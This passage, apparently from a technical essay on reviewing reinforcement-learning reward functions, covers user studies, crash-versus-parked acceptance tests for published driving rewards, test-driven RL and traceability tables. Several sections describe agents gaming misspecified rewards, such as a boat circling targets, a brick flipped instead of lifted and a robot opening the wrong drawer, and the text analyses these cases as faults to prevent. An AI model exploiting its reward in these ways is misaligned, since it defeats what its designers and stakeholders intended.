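In Booth and colleagues' study, 83% of participants set rewards by weighing how good each condition was. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would visit each condition. The researchers identify this way of setting rewards as the main cause of the invalid functions. Training maximises the sum of rewards over the whole run, so a mildly good condition that the agent can hold indefinitely may earn more in total than an excellent one that is hard to reach.

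Designers who recognize a mistake in a reward function can still make it. Participant P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the function P23 submitted, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gives 0.5 for that condition. With the food nine steps away, a typical trip earns 14.05, while drinking for the same time earns 14.5. With the food three steps away, the trip earns 11.35 and drinking earns 8.5. Whether the function rewards the intended behavior therefore depends on the map, so a reviewer needs to see both.

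The study tested how well people check their own work, and they may be poor judges of it. Boehm and Basili give the example of a 1987 experiment on spreadsheets, which, like reward functions, are short sets of formulas. Experienced developers produced 27 spreadsheets and felt confident in them, but 44% contained nontrivial defects. A second reader might have caught P25's error, particularly one who knew to compare the trip with staying put.

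### Reading does not show how well an agent will learn

A reviewer can in principle work out which behaviour is optimal for a reward function, but this doesn't show how quickly a particular algorithm will learn that behaviour. Booth and colleagues trained agents with thousands of reward functions in the same grid world and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent fed during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again.

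They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Settings compared | Reward functions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
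| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning are learning algorithms. A τ of 0.07 means the two rankings agree on only about 54% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each score averages just ten agents, but some differences are far too large to be noise. Over 1,000 repetitions with the function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents spent an estimated 43 to 51 steps per run in the fed state at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 2 to 10 at 0.99.

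The experts' own choices showed a similar pattern. Booth and colleagues studied 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on all of these functions with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 participants, an earlier function clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. Participant P20, for example, abandoned a function that kept DDQN agents fed for about 28 steps per run and submitted one that kept them fed for about 0.2. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting the reward to an algorithm. The test makes it fairly easy for an earlier function to win, because participants tried about four functions each and an earlier one had to win with only one of the three algorithms. But it does show that the submitted functions were often not the best their designers had tried.

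Reviewers should therefore judge which behavior a reward function favors and use experiments to measure how quickly agents learn from it. This is another reason to write the true reward and the shaping separately. Booth and colleagues recommend a similar split.

### Predicting behaviour is easier than writing a reward

People without training can apparently read simple reward functions quite well. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. The tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to pick up a passenger and keep its battery charged. The reward function was a table of scores, one for each combination of a fact and an action. An entry might give 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase.

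Half of the participants saw a completed table and chose which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. They were right in 91% of cases (41 of 45), where guessing would give 33%. The other half saw a video of a behaviour and had to fill in a table that would produce it. They succeeded in 47% of cases (21 of 45). In four of those 21, other behaviours were equally good under the participant's table, so the agent might have done something else. Counting those four as failures lowers the success rate to 38%.

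People wrote correct rewards more often in two follow-ups. In one, five people did all three tasks with videos that highlighted when a fact stopped being true, and 67% of their reward tables were correct. In the other, 15 people did only the suitcase task and scored facts without actions, and 67% of their tables were also correct. The groups are too small, and the tasks too different, to say how much of the improvement came from the changes. But the way a form presents the task probably matters. When participants wrote goals (lists of facts that should be true at the end) instead of rewards, their success rate rose from 18% in the main study to 73% with the highlighted videos.

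The 91% is encouraging for review, but the test was easy. The tasks were deterministic, with six or seven facts and four or five actions. Rani and colleagues also note that the agents could not get stuck in loops, which excludes the fault in P25's reward and in the bicycle's. The participants also saw the right answer as one of three videos, whereas a reviewer of the CoastRunners reward would first have had to imagine a boat circling in a lagoon.

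These results suggest that a reviewer should see behaviours alongside the code. Ordinary people can often tell which of two behaviours a reward would produce, but to judge whether the reward is correct, they have to search through everything the agent might do.

### What helps a reviewer

Designers can begin by writing out each term in plain language, with its units. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose asking why each objective matters until the answers reach something more fundamental. For instance, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then picks a measurable proxy for each objective. In one of their driving examples, peak acceleration or jerk is the proxy for collisions. A cyclist who read that in plain language might object at once that a heavy car can hit a cyclist without slowing down much.

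Weights are easier to judge as exchange rates. Suppose a taxi's reward function subtracts 1 for each minute of the trip and 20 for each time the car passes too close to a cyclist. The function then favors a close pass whenever it saves more than 20 minutes. Many stakeholders would have an opinion about that trade, even though few have one about the number 20.

Breaking a reward down visually also seems to help. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested several kinds of explanation, including bars for the separate parts of the reward, on people watching an agent play a strategy game. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. P25 overlooked this principle, but someone who understands it may still miss a bad reward. Long reward functions may need their terms grouped. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization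 of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) cites an earlier study in which broader concepts, used in place of the raw features of a reward, balanced understanding and effort well. But a group called "safety" could conceal a badly measured term.

Video also has limits. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers rated recordings of trained agents. Their judgements of whether an agent had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark score for a set of robot-arm tasks (0.78), but poorly for tasks in which a robot cares for a patient (0.36). One policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, so reviewers also need the measurements.

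Designers can also use numerical aids. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports a trial in which 11 practitioners tuned reward weights with and without one.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers may understand a reward function perfectly and still disagree about it. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* agreed well on whether agents had completed their tasks (a correlation of 0.83), but less on whether the behaviour looked natural (0.54). They had little trouble rating gross failures. For one set of humanoid robot tasks, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were zero. It was harder to rate agents that completed the task in a slightly odd way. In a study by Ma and colleagues, people comparing racing agents also disagreed about a fifth of the time.

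Stakeholders may disagree because they have different information, which talking may settle, or because they have different interests. A passenger in a hurry might accept passing close to a cyclist to save five minutes, while the cyclist might not accept it to save three hours. If two stakeholders rank the same pair of trips in opposite orders, no reward function can agree with both. A weight halfway between their wishes may satisfy neither, and the code won't show that it was a compromise. Reviewers can't resolve this conflict by reading more carefully, but they can record who objected and who made the decision, so that nobody assumes everyone wanted the chosen weight.

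### When reviewers are wrong about the agent

Agreement can also mislead, because everyone may share a false belief about what the agent can do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an example with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has mixed up the switches writes a reward that makes the agent press the wrong one. The reward is correct in the world as the supervisor imagines it, so it would still look right when the supervisor reread it.

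Mechergui and Sreedharan represent what a person wants as limits on how often the agent visits certain states, such as "never" for a dangerous one. The person will accept a reward function if every policy the person thinks it could produce stays within those limits. The reward function is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real environment breaks a limit. The researchers prove that there may be no reward function that the person would accept and that also works in the real environment. In the switch example, any reward function that makes the agent press the correct switch looks wrong to the supervisor.

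Their proof relies on a reward that depends on the current state and the action but not on the state the action leads to. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward function would work in both the imagined world and the real one, because the agent would use whichever switch led there. This is a good reason to follow the textbook advice to reward outcomes rather than methods, but that advice does not help with outcomes that nobody thought to mention because they seemed impossible.

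Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore suggest asking people about states. Their algorithm uses the person's reward and beliefs to infer which states the person expects the agent to reach or avoid. If the real agent cannot satisfy all of these expectations, the algorithm generates questions such as "do I need to avoid this state?" In five kinds of grid world, it needed between about 1 and 14 questions on average and took less than five minutes. A modified version of an existing method, which involves no questions, violated at least one expectation on average in almost every setting. However, the answers came from a program with access to the correct answers, and the algorithm had a full description of the person's false beliefs. In practice, a reviewer would have to discover those beliefs, for example by asking people what they expect the agent to do and why.

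### A review procedure

None of these studies measured how many faults people find when they review someone else's reward function. The procedure below combines the best-supported practices, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Assemble what the reviewers need.** This includes the reward code, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run, a description of the environment, and a record of what the stakeholders agreed. Without that record, reviewers can find contradictions but not broken agreements.
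2. **Separate the true reward from the shaping.** Stakeholders review the true reward, with each term in plain words and each weight as an exchange rate. Someone with the mathematics checks the shaping.
3. **Give each reviewer a different fault to look for.** One looks for rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly, another for measurements that could come apart from the outcome, another for missing requirements, and another for wrong weights. Someone who knows the simulator looks for physical assumptions that an agent could exploit.
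4. **Add up rewards over time.** For every condition or loop that the agent could maintain, compare the return with that of doing the task over the same number of steps. Repeat the sum for the easiest and hardest layouts. For P25's function, this takes a few minutes.
5. **Ask for predictions.** Each reviewer writes down, alone, what the agent will do and why. The designer then shows several possible behaviours, including unpleasant ones, with the return of each broken down by term and with measurements of anything that video would hide. A wrong prediction points to a confusing reward or a false belief about the agent.
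6. **Collect the findings in writing.** Meetings found few new faults and lost some that reviewers had already noticed, so it makes sense to save them for disagreements. Where stakeholders want different things, record the decision and who made it.
7. **Review again when the conditions change.** This includes a new discount factor, map or simulator, even if nobody has edited the reward code.

Reviewing a reward function takes little time. Wagner puts the best reading speed for inspections at about one page an hour, and many reward functions would fit on a page. Even with several reviewers and a day for the sums and predictions, the review would take much less time than the ten days needed to train one production-level agent for Gran Turismo.

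## What can acceptance tests on example behaviour catch?

Opinions from a review of a reward function are easy to lose. For example, a reviewer might notice that the agent could get more reward by standing still, and the designer raises a weight to prevent it. A few months later, a colleague who never heard of the problem lowers the weight again. Software teams guard against this with acceptance tests. Each test is a concrete example with an expected result that the customer and the developers have agreed on in advance, such as "an order of £60 has free delivery". The customer can judge the example without reading code, and a computer can repeat the test after every change.

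### How to test a reward function

For a reward function, the example is a pair of trajectories, and the verdict is which of them is better. The test has four steps:

1. Write or record two complete runs of behaviour.
2. Ask the stakeholders which run they would rather have, before they see any returns.
3. Calculate the return of each run from the reward code.
4. Fail the reward function if the run they like less has an equal or higher return.

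These tests don't require training a policy. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a minimal example in which a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for a crash. A drive with four steps of progress and then a crash has a return of 3, while a car that stays parked has a return of 0. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, so the reward function fails the test because it scores the crash higher.

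The written example needs to include only the quantities that the reward function uses, such as distance, time and whether the car crashed, so that the tester can calculate a return.

The runs should be complete, because short clips are harder to judge. A car that drives away from its destination for five seconds may be lost, or it may be avoiding roadworks. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares two accounts of how people judge such clips, either by adding up the rewards within the clip or by considering how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. The paper proves that learning a reward function by assuming the first account may produce the wrong optimal policies, even with unlimited data. A reward function may therefore be right even if it scores a clip differently from how a person would.

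### Crashing or staying parked

Knox and colleagues applied this kind of test to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They gathered every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find in the leading robotics and machine learning venues, added some from respected driving venues, and arbitrarily chose ten of the resulting 19 to study in full. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers for the missing details. A collision appeared to be impossible in one task, which left nine reward functions to test.

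They considered three trajectories. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In another, it stays where somebody last parked it. In the third, it arrives safely. These are the estimated returns:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban driving (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Urban driving from camera images (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
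| Urban driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Urban driving with a hard-coded target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Intersection with a blocked view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For LeTS-Drive, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71. Their own formula gives about −2,342, which also matches the rest of their calculation.)

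Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than parking. In the one for CARLA, a driving simulator, the car gets 1 for each metre of progress, so it has 500 by the halfway point, plus 3 for gaining speed. It loses 2 for swerving out of its lane as it crashes and 0.00002 for the crash itself, which wrecks the car. The crash penalty would have to be above 501 to put the crash below parking. In the reward function with the hard-coded target speed, the crash penalty is 1, which is what the car gains in a tenth of a second of good driving.

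The problem is how rewards add up, as it was with participant P25's reward in the Hungry-Thirsty study. A one-off penalty that looks large next to the reward for a single step can be tiny next to the total reward for a drive.

All nine reward functions give arriving safely the highest of the three returns, so the car may still behave well if a safe drive is possible and training finds it. The wrong order matters when no safe drive is possible. If the roads were so icy that every trip would end in a crash halfway, seven of these reward functions would still give a higher return for setting off than for not setting off.

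The returns are estimates. Knox and colleagues assumed that the car earned as much as it plausibly could before the crash, that a trip was 1 km long where they had no better information, and that later rewards were not discounted. Most of the gaps are so wide that other reasonable assumptions probably wouldn't reverse them. Knox and colleagues didn't calculate returns for the nine papers outside the chosen ten, but from reading those reward functions they expected a similar proportion to fail.

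An example should state how long each run lasts and what ends it. In LeTS-Drive, the reward is −1 for every second, and Knox and colleagues assumed that the parked car waits for the full time limit of 120 seconds. If it waited for only 30 seconds, its return would be −30, slightly better than the −31.4 for arriving safely.

### How much risk does a reward function allow?

The reward functions for the intersection and the crowd rank the three outcomes correctly. An agent trained on them may still crash far too often, because it chooses between policies with uncertain results. Knox and colleagues measure this with an indifference test.

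Take three trajectories: a bad one (A), a middling one that the agent can have for certain (B), and a good one (C). Now imagine a gamble that leads to C with probability p and to A otherwise. At some value of p, the gamble has the same expected return as B:

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A)).

In the driving example from earlier, safe arrival has a return of 10, parking 0 and a crash −50, so p = 50/60 = 5/6. Under these returns, a policy that crashes on one trip in six is as good as staying parked, and any policy that crashes less often is better, which few stakeholders would agree with.

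The same calculation, run in reverse, converts the highest crash rate stakeholders would accept into the return a crash should have. A crash needs a return of −9,990 if the limit is one trip in 1,000, and −999,990 if it is one trip in 100,000.

For the intersection, Knox and colleagues found p = 0.835, which is again about one crash in six trips. For the crowd they found p = 0.962, or one crash in 26 trips. To compare these figures with human drivers, they converted them into distances. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus half a trip that ended in the crash, so the distance per crash is

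(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

This comes to 0.11 km for the intersection and 1.02 km for the crowd. The United States lets sober 16- and 17-year-olds drive but forbids anyone to drive drunk, so Knox and colleagues treat the crash rates of sober and drunk teenagers as rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one was for a racing game and shouldn't be judged by the standards of real roads. Even the strictest, the one for the crowd, would score driving above parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The distances depend on rough guesses about trip length, but if they were off by a factor of ten, the gap would still be about 200 times.

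A test's result can also depend on the learning algorithm's settings. Suppose a car earns 1 per metre at 60 km/h and crashes after 500 metres, with a penalty of 1,000. Without discounting, the drive has a return of −500 and ranks below parking, as it should. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, the penalty arrives 300 steps after the start and counts for only about 49, while the progress counts for about 158. The return is now about +109, so the drive ranks above parking and the reward function fails the test. Knox's slides recommend no discounting for tasks that end, but note that most algorithms discount anyway, usually with a factor of 0.99 or less. It is therefore sensible to run each test with both the task's discount factor and the algorithm's.

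The slides also warn about clipping, which means limiting rewards to a fixed range. If an algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, a crash penalty of 1,000,000 becomes 1. If arriving earns 1 and parking earns 0, driving would then earn the same average reward as parking when half of all trips end in a crash.

### Do heavy penalties stop an agent from learning?

One objection is that a reward function strict enough to pass these tests would be useless for training. Suppose a crash has a return of −9,990 and an agent early in training crashes on half of its trips. Driving then has an expected return of −4,990, and parking has 0. Parking is the better choice at that skill level, so the agent learns to stay parked and never improves at driving.

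Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or adding explicit shaping. They argue that a small penalty is a poor solution, because whether a given penalty keeps the car parked depends on how well the car currently drives. The penalty would have to rise as the driving improved, even though what stakeholders want would not change. They propose fixing the true penalty at the level stakeholders would accept, training with a much smaller one at first, and raising it gradually to the true value. After that the agent is training on the true reward function, so the smaller early penalty does not change which policy is best.

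This answers the objection as it applies to the specification, because the acceptance tests apply to the true reward function, not the temporary one. It is less clear that the training would work. Knox and colleagues did not try it, and they list a demonstration as future work.

### A test for loops

To check for loopholes, Knox and colleagues take an odd run by a trained agent, change it as little as possible to make it acceptable, and compare the returns of the two runs. They found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already removed them by trial and error. In the one example they cite, which is mild, a racing car stayed in the centre of the track, where its reward was highest, instead of taking the best line.

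The unusual run can also be imaginary. For example, a boat race modelled on CoastRunners lasts 100 steps, and the reward for finishing is 10. Three targets on the way are worth 1 each and reappear every 10 steps. A boat that hits each target once and finishes scores 10 + 3 = 13. A boat that circles the targets for the whole race scores 3 on each of ten laps, or 30. The stakeholders want the boat to finish, so the reward function fails the test.

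The obvious fix is a bigger bonus for finishing. The bonus must exceed 27, because circling earns 30 and finishing earns only 3 without it. But if someone later extends the race to 1,000 steps, circling earns 300 and the bonus must exceed 297.

A bigger bonus also leaves another loophole open. Suppose it takes 40 steps to reach the finish. A boat could circle for the first 60 steps of the 100-step race, earn 18, and then collect the bonus. Its total would be 15 higher than that of a boat that goes straight to the finish and earns 3 from the targets, whatever the size of the bonus. For the reward to pass this test, the designer has to change its structure. Each target could give a reward only once, or each step could carry a penalty of more than 0.3, so that a ten-step lap loses more than the 3 it earns.

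Most hand-written reward functions are weighted sums, and for these a computer can find such dead ends automatically. If f is the weight on finishing and t is the weight on each target, the two verdicts become inequalities:

- Finishing is better than circling: f + 3t > 30t, so f > 27t.
- Finishing directly is better than circling first: f + 3t > f + 18t, so t < 0.

Each verdict rules out some weights. If any weights satisfy every verdict, linear programming will find them. If none do, the stakeholders have contradicted themselves or the reward function lacks a term it needs. Here the only weights that satisfy every verdict penalise hitting targets, which strongly suggests that the target term itself is wrong.

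Knox and colleagues make the same point with a driving example. If a reward function measures progress as the share of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half of its trips and never sets off on the others. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car for their own commutes, because a cancelled ride is less of a nuisance than being left halfway. Changing the weight on progress cannot make the second car score higher, so the reward function would need another term, such as one for arriving.

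### Tests of code and tests of intent

Programmers already test reward code with unit tests, which check that a small piece of code gives the expected output for a given input. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes reward functions and basic unit tests check that the code runs and that its output has the right shape and type. These tests are useful because they catch reward functions that stop with an error, but all seven of the reward functions that favour crashing could pass them.

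In *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning*, Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023) built a much more thorough set of tests. They specified reinforcement learning problems and a family of learning algorithms mathematically, then wrote property-based tests, which check that a general rule holds on many generated inputs. They evaluated the tests with mutation testing, planting small errors in working programs and counting how many the tests detected. For three quarters of the agents, the tests caught 90% of the errors. Generic tests, which work for any problem written with their library and require no extra effort from the programmer, caught almost half of all the errors.

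Unit tests are a form of verification, because they compare the code with a specification that somebody has already written. In the CARLA reward, a unit test might check that full collision damage subtracts exactly 0.00002, and the code would pass because it follows the formula. An acceptance test checks whether stakeholders want a formula that ranks a wrecked car above a parked one. A project needs both, and the unit tests should come first, because a return calculated by faulty code can't show whether the intended formula matches what the designer wants.

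### Replacing the reward function with tests

If stakeholders agree on tests more easily than on rewards, a designer might train the agent directly on the tests. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) does this with two kinds of test, both applied to whole trajectories. A pass-fail test checks a requirement, such as "the robot's torso stays upright at every step". An indicative test gives a number, such as average speed, which helps the agent learn. The aim is a policy whose trajectories pass every pass-fail test, and all trajectories that do so count as equally good.

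The learning algorithm still needs a reward at each step, so the system learns one during training. It repeatedly compares pairs of trajectories by fixed rules:

1. The trajectory that passes more pass-fail tests is better.
2. If the numbers are equal, the trajectory that passes the harder test is better, where the hardest test is the one with the lowest pass rate so far.
3. If that does not settle the matter, the indicative tests decide, starting with the measure that has improved least.

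One neural network learns a return that agrees with these comparisons, and another divides that return among the steps. Yu and colleagues prove that training moves the policy no further from the ideal set of policies, provided that trajectories closer to passing everything have higher returns. But the rules above are only a rough guide to closeness, so the proof does not fully cover their system.

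They compared it with the standard hand-written rewards for several simulated robots. These are the average results for a walking robot that had to run:

| Measure | Target | Hand-written reward | Test-driven, version 1 | Test-driven, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness (cosine of torso angle) | at least 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Torso height | at least 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Speed | at least 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 | 6.45 |

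The hand-written reward gives standing height three times the weight of uprightness, yet the robot trained on it ran too low. The test-driven robots met both posture targets at a similar or slightly lower speed. None of the three robots ran fast enough to meet the full specification. Adding a requirement was also easy. When Yu and colleagues included a test that the torso must reach a height of 1.5 at some point, the robot learned to run in jumps.

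Thresholds help with validation because a stakeholder can say that a torso must stay above a certain height without knowing anything about weights. But the comparison rules also contain trade-offs. Suppose a self-driving car has four tests: it arrives, it is on time, the ride is smooth and it hits nobody. A car that clips a cyclist and carries on could pass three of them, while a car that arrives safely but late, after a bumpy ride, passes two. The first rule would rank the car that hit the cyclist higher. Yu and colleagues say that designers can change the priorities to suit the task, but then someone has to decide how much each requirement matters, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

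A missing test also causes the same trouble as a missing reward term. The test-driven robots moved less steadily than the one with the hand-written reward. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a test for steadiness, such as a limit on how much the torso height varies. Designers write these tests by hand, so the tests need validation too. Before training, stakeholders could apply the tests to a few example trajectories and check whether they agree with the results.

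### Who supplies the examples?

Knox and colleagues themselves supplied the trajectories and judged which was better, presuming that any reasonable group of stakeholders would prefer a parked car to a crashed one. That presumption is safe for such an extreme case, but it would not be for a test of how close a car may pass to a cyclist, where stakeholders disagree.

Designers also have trouble finding their own blind spots, since someone who hasn't thought of circling will not write a test for it. Domain experts can contribute accidents and near misses from their own work, and people the agent would affect can describe what they fear it might do. Designers can also draw on published failures, such as the circling bicycle or the flipped brick, and ask what the equivalent would be in the new task.

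Software can also make up the pairs, as in a method Shi and Knox propose for composing "would you rather" questions. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, so the software picks the question that cuts the remaining set roughly in half. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of reward terms, R is the size of the initial set of weights and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. The method saves the stakeholder time by skipping questions that earlier answers have settled. For the same reason it can't detect inconsistent answers, so it would be worth repeating a few questions as a check.

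Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested a related method on three simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to diabetes patients and driving on a highway. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they choose the reward terms and a plausible range for each. The software invents trajectories by drawing a random total for each term, such as the number of critical cases and the severity of lockdown. It shows pairs that differ in at most two totals, so that they are easier to compare. The resulting reward functions agreed with a reference reward more closely than those a language model wrote directly, and did at least as well as those learned from real trajectories.

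These results suggest that imagined examples can be good enough, even though many may be physically impossible. However, the verdicts came from the reference reward or a language model, so the experiments do not show how well people would answer such questions.

Examples that list only totals also miss whatever the reward function misses. Popov and colleagues' robot arm flipped a Lego brick over instead of lifting it. In a list of totals, that run would appear as "the brick was above 3 cm for 90 steps", and a stakeholder would approve it. Totals can help to set the weights, but stakeholders can tell whether a term measures the right thing only if at least some examples describe or show what the agent did.

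### What does passing prove?

Failing an acceptance test proves that the reward function disagrees with the stakeholders about at least one pair of trajectories, but a reward function that passes may still disagree with them about pairs outside the test. In the boat race, a reward function with a finishing bonus of 28 passes the test that compares going straight to the finish with circling for the whole race, but it still rewards circling for 60 steps more than going straight to the finish.

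A reward can pass a test on example behaviour and still reinforce a failure during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CriticHack* for rewards that a neural network computes from camera images, but the finding applies to written rewards too. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Overall, the reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Training on this reward raised the robot's success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, but the share of runs in which it failed the task and opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0%. Training on a correct signal for task completion raised the success rate by a similar amount and left the wrong-drawer rate almost unchanged.

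The explanation is that most failed runs achieved little and got low scores from the reward model, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored almost as well as success. Training therefore replaced the low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer openings. Tests that compared only successes with failures would have missed most of this problem. A test that compared two failures, opening the wrong drawer and opening nothing, would have exposed it, provided the stakeholders considered the wrong drawer worse.

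Knox and colleagues' most revealing test also compares two failures, a crashed car and a parked one, neither of which gets the passenger home. A large share of the tests should compare failures in this way, because an agent fails most of the time early in training and the reward function determines which failures it moves towards. Designers tend to think about success, so they may need a reminder to write these tests.

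A perfect result becomes unrealistic as the number of pairs grows, and Muslimani and colleagues score the overall level of agreement instead. For a small set of tests, mutation testing can find gaps. The designer damages the reward function, for instance by deleting a term, reversing a sign or dividing a weight by ten, and runs the acceptance tests again. If the designer deletes the penalty for passing too close to a cyclist and every test still passes, none of the tests depends on that penalty, and one that does should be added. Nobody seems to have tried this on reward functions, but it would take only a few minutes and require no training.

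## Can every reward term be traced to something a stakeholder asked for?

If a designer deletes one term from a reward function and every acceptance test still passes, either a test is missing or nobody needed the term. To find out which, the designer has to know why somebody added the term, but reward code rarely includes the reason. Traceability means recording those reasons and linking each part of a specification back to the requirement behind it and forward to the tests that check it.

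### Links back and links forward

In 1994, Gotel and Finkelstein distinguished backward links from forward links in *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*. Backward links cover a requirement's history before it enters the specification, showing who wanted what and how several people's statements became one requirement. Forward links cover what happens to it afterwards in the design, code and tests.

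Gotel and Finkelstein's study took a year and involved more than 100 practitioners. Most of the problems people attributed to poor traceability came from missing backward links, which connect a requirement to its origins, while the available tools mainly supported forward ones. Gotel and Finkelstein thought formal methods, which turn a specification into a program automatically, could solve the forward problems but would not help trace a requirement's origins, which lie in conversations and meetings. The people who could record those origins also have little incentive to do so, because the extra work mostly benefits somebody else. Practitioners therefore often relied on finding someone who remembered.

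Backward links also have to connect statements written in different kinds of language. *Pre-Requirement Specification Traceability* (Ravichandar, Arthur and Pérez-Quiñones, 2007) gives the example of a course website. The users need somewhere for students and staff to share ideas, and one of the resulting requirements is that only staff can write in the announcements section. Someone who read only that requirement would have trouble guessing the need. The need behind a reward term is even harder to guess, since the term may consist of a sensor reading and a number.

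### Is it worth the effort?

Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed tested the benefits of trace links in a controlled experiment, which Mäder summarises in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017). They gave 71 people real tasks from two existing software projects, with trace links for half of the tasks and none for the rest. With the links, people worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

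Mäder also describes a follow-up study of 24 open-source projects, which found a significant relationship between traceability and the number of defects in a component. This is weaker evidence, because careful teams may both keep better links and write better code. Both studies concern links between requirements and ordinary code. The evidence on backward links is mostly opinion. *The benefits of pre-requirements specification traceability* (2022), a literature review and survey of practitioners, concludes that the benefits depend strongly on who uses the links and for what task.

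The main objection to tracing is its cost. Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz (2023), in *Why don't we trace?*, surveyed 55 practitioners and interviewed 14. Participants did most of their tracing by hand, and the cost discouraged them from doing more, even though they expected the benefits to outweigh it. *Value-Based Requirements Traceability* adds that companies usually don't know how they will use a link when they record it. Based on three case studies, it recommends recording rough links quickly and refining the ones that prove valuable.

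Effort is less of a problem for reward functions because they are short. A function with six terms needs a table with six rows, which the designer could probably fill in within an hour or two if the stakeholders are available. Keeping the table current is harder, because a row goes out of date as soon as somebody changes a weight without editing the table. Software can help with the forward links. The tool that Arief and colleagues built scans a project for requirement numbers, links them to tests and reports any requirement that should have a test but lacks one. People still have to write the links back to users' needs, and the tool does not warn them when a need changes.

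### A trace table for a hospital robot

A robot carries medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. It can refuse an order, which gives a return of 0. Its reward function has six terms:

| Stakeholder | Requirement | Term | Source of the weight | Outcome or guidance | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Medicine reaches the ward | +120 on arrival | Fixed first, as the reference for the others | Outcome | A 5-minute delivery beats refusing the order |
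| Nurses | Patients don't wait long | −0.1 per second on the way | After 20 minutes, nurses would rather fetch it themselves | Outcome | A 15-minute delivery beats refusing the order |
| Ward manager | Patients don't wait long | −60 if the trip takes over 10 minutes | A round number | Outcome | A 9-minute delivery beats an 11-minute one |
| Safety officer | The robot doesn't hit anyone | −90,000 per collision | At most one collision in 1,000 trips | Outcome | Refusing the order beats a collision |
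| None | None | −1 per second within 30 cm of a wall | Trial and error | Guidance | None |
| Designer | Faster learning | Potential-based shaping for progress | Any weight leaves the ranking unchanged | Guidance | Mathematical check |
| Patients | Quiet at night | None | None | None | None |

Some of the weights follow from what stakeholders said. A 20-minute delivery loses 1,200 seconds × 0.1 = 120 for time, the same amount it gains on arrival. A typical five-minute trip returns 120 − 30 = 90, so 999 good trips earn 89,910, about as much as one collision loses.

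The table exposes three faults.

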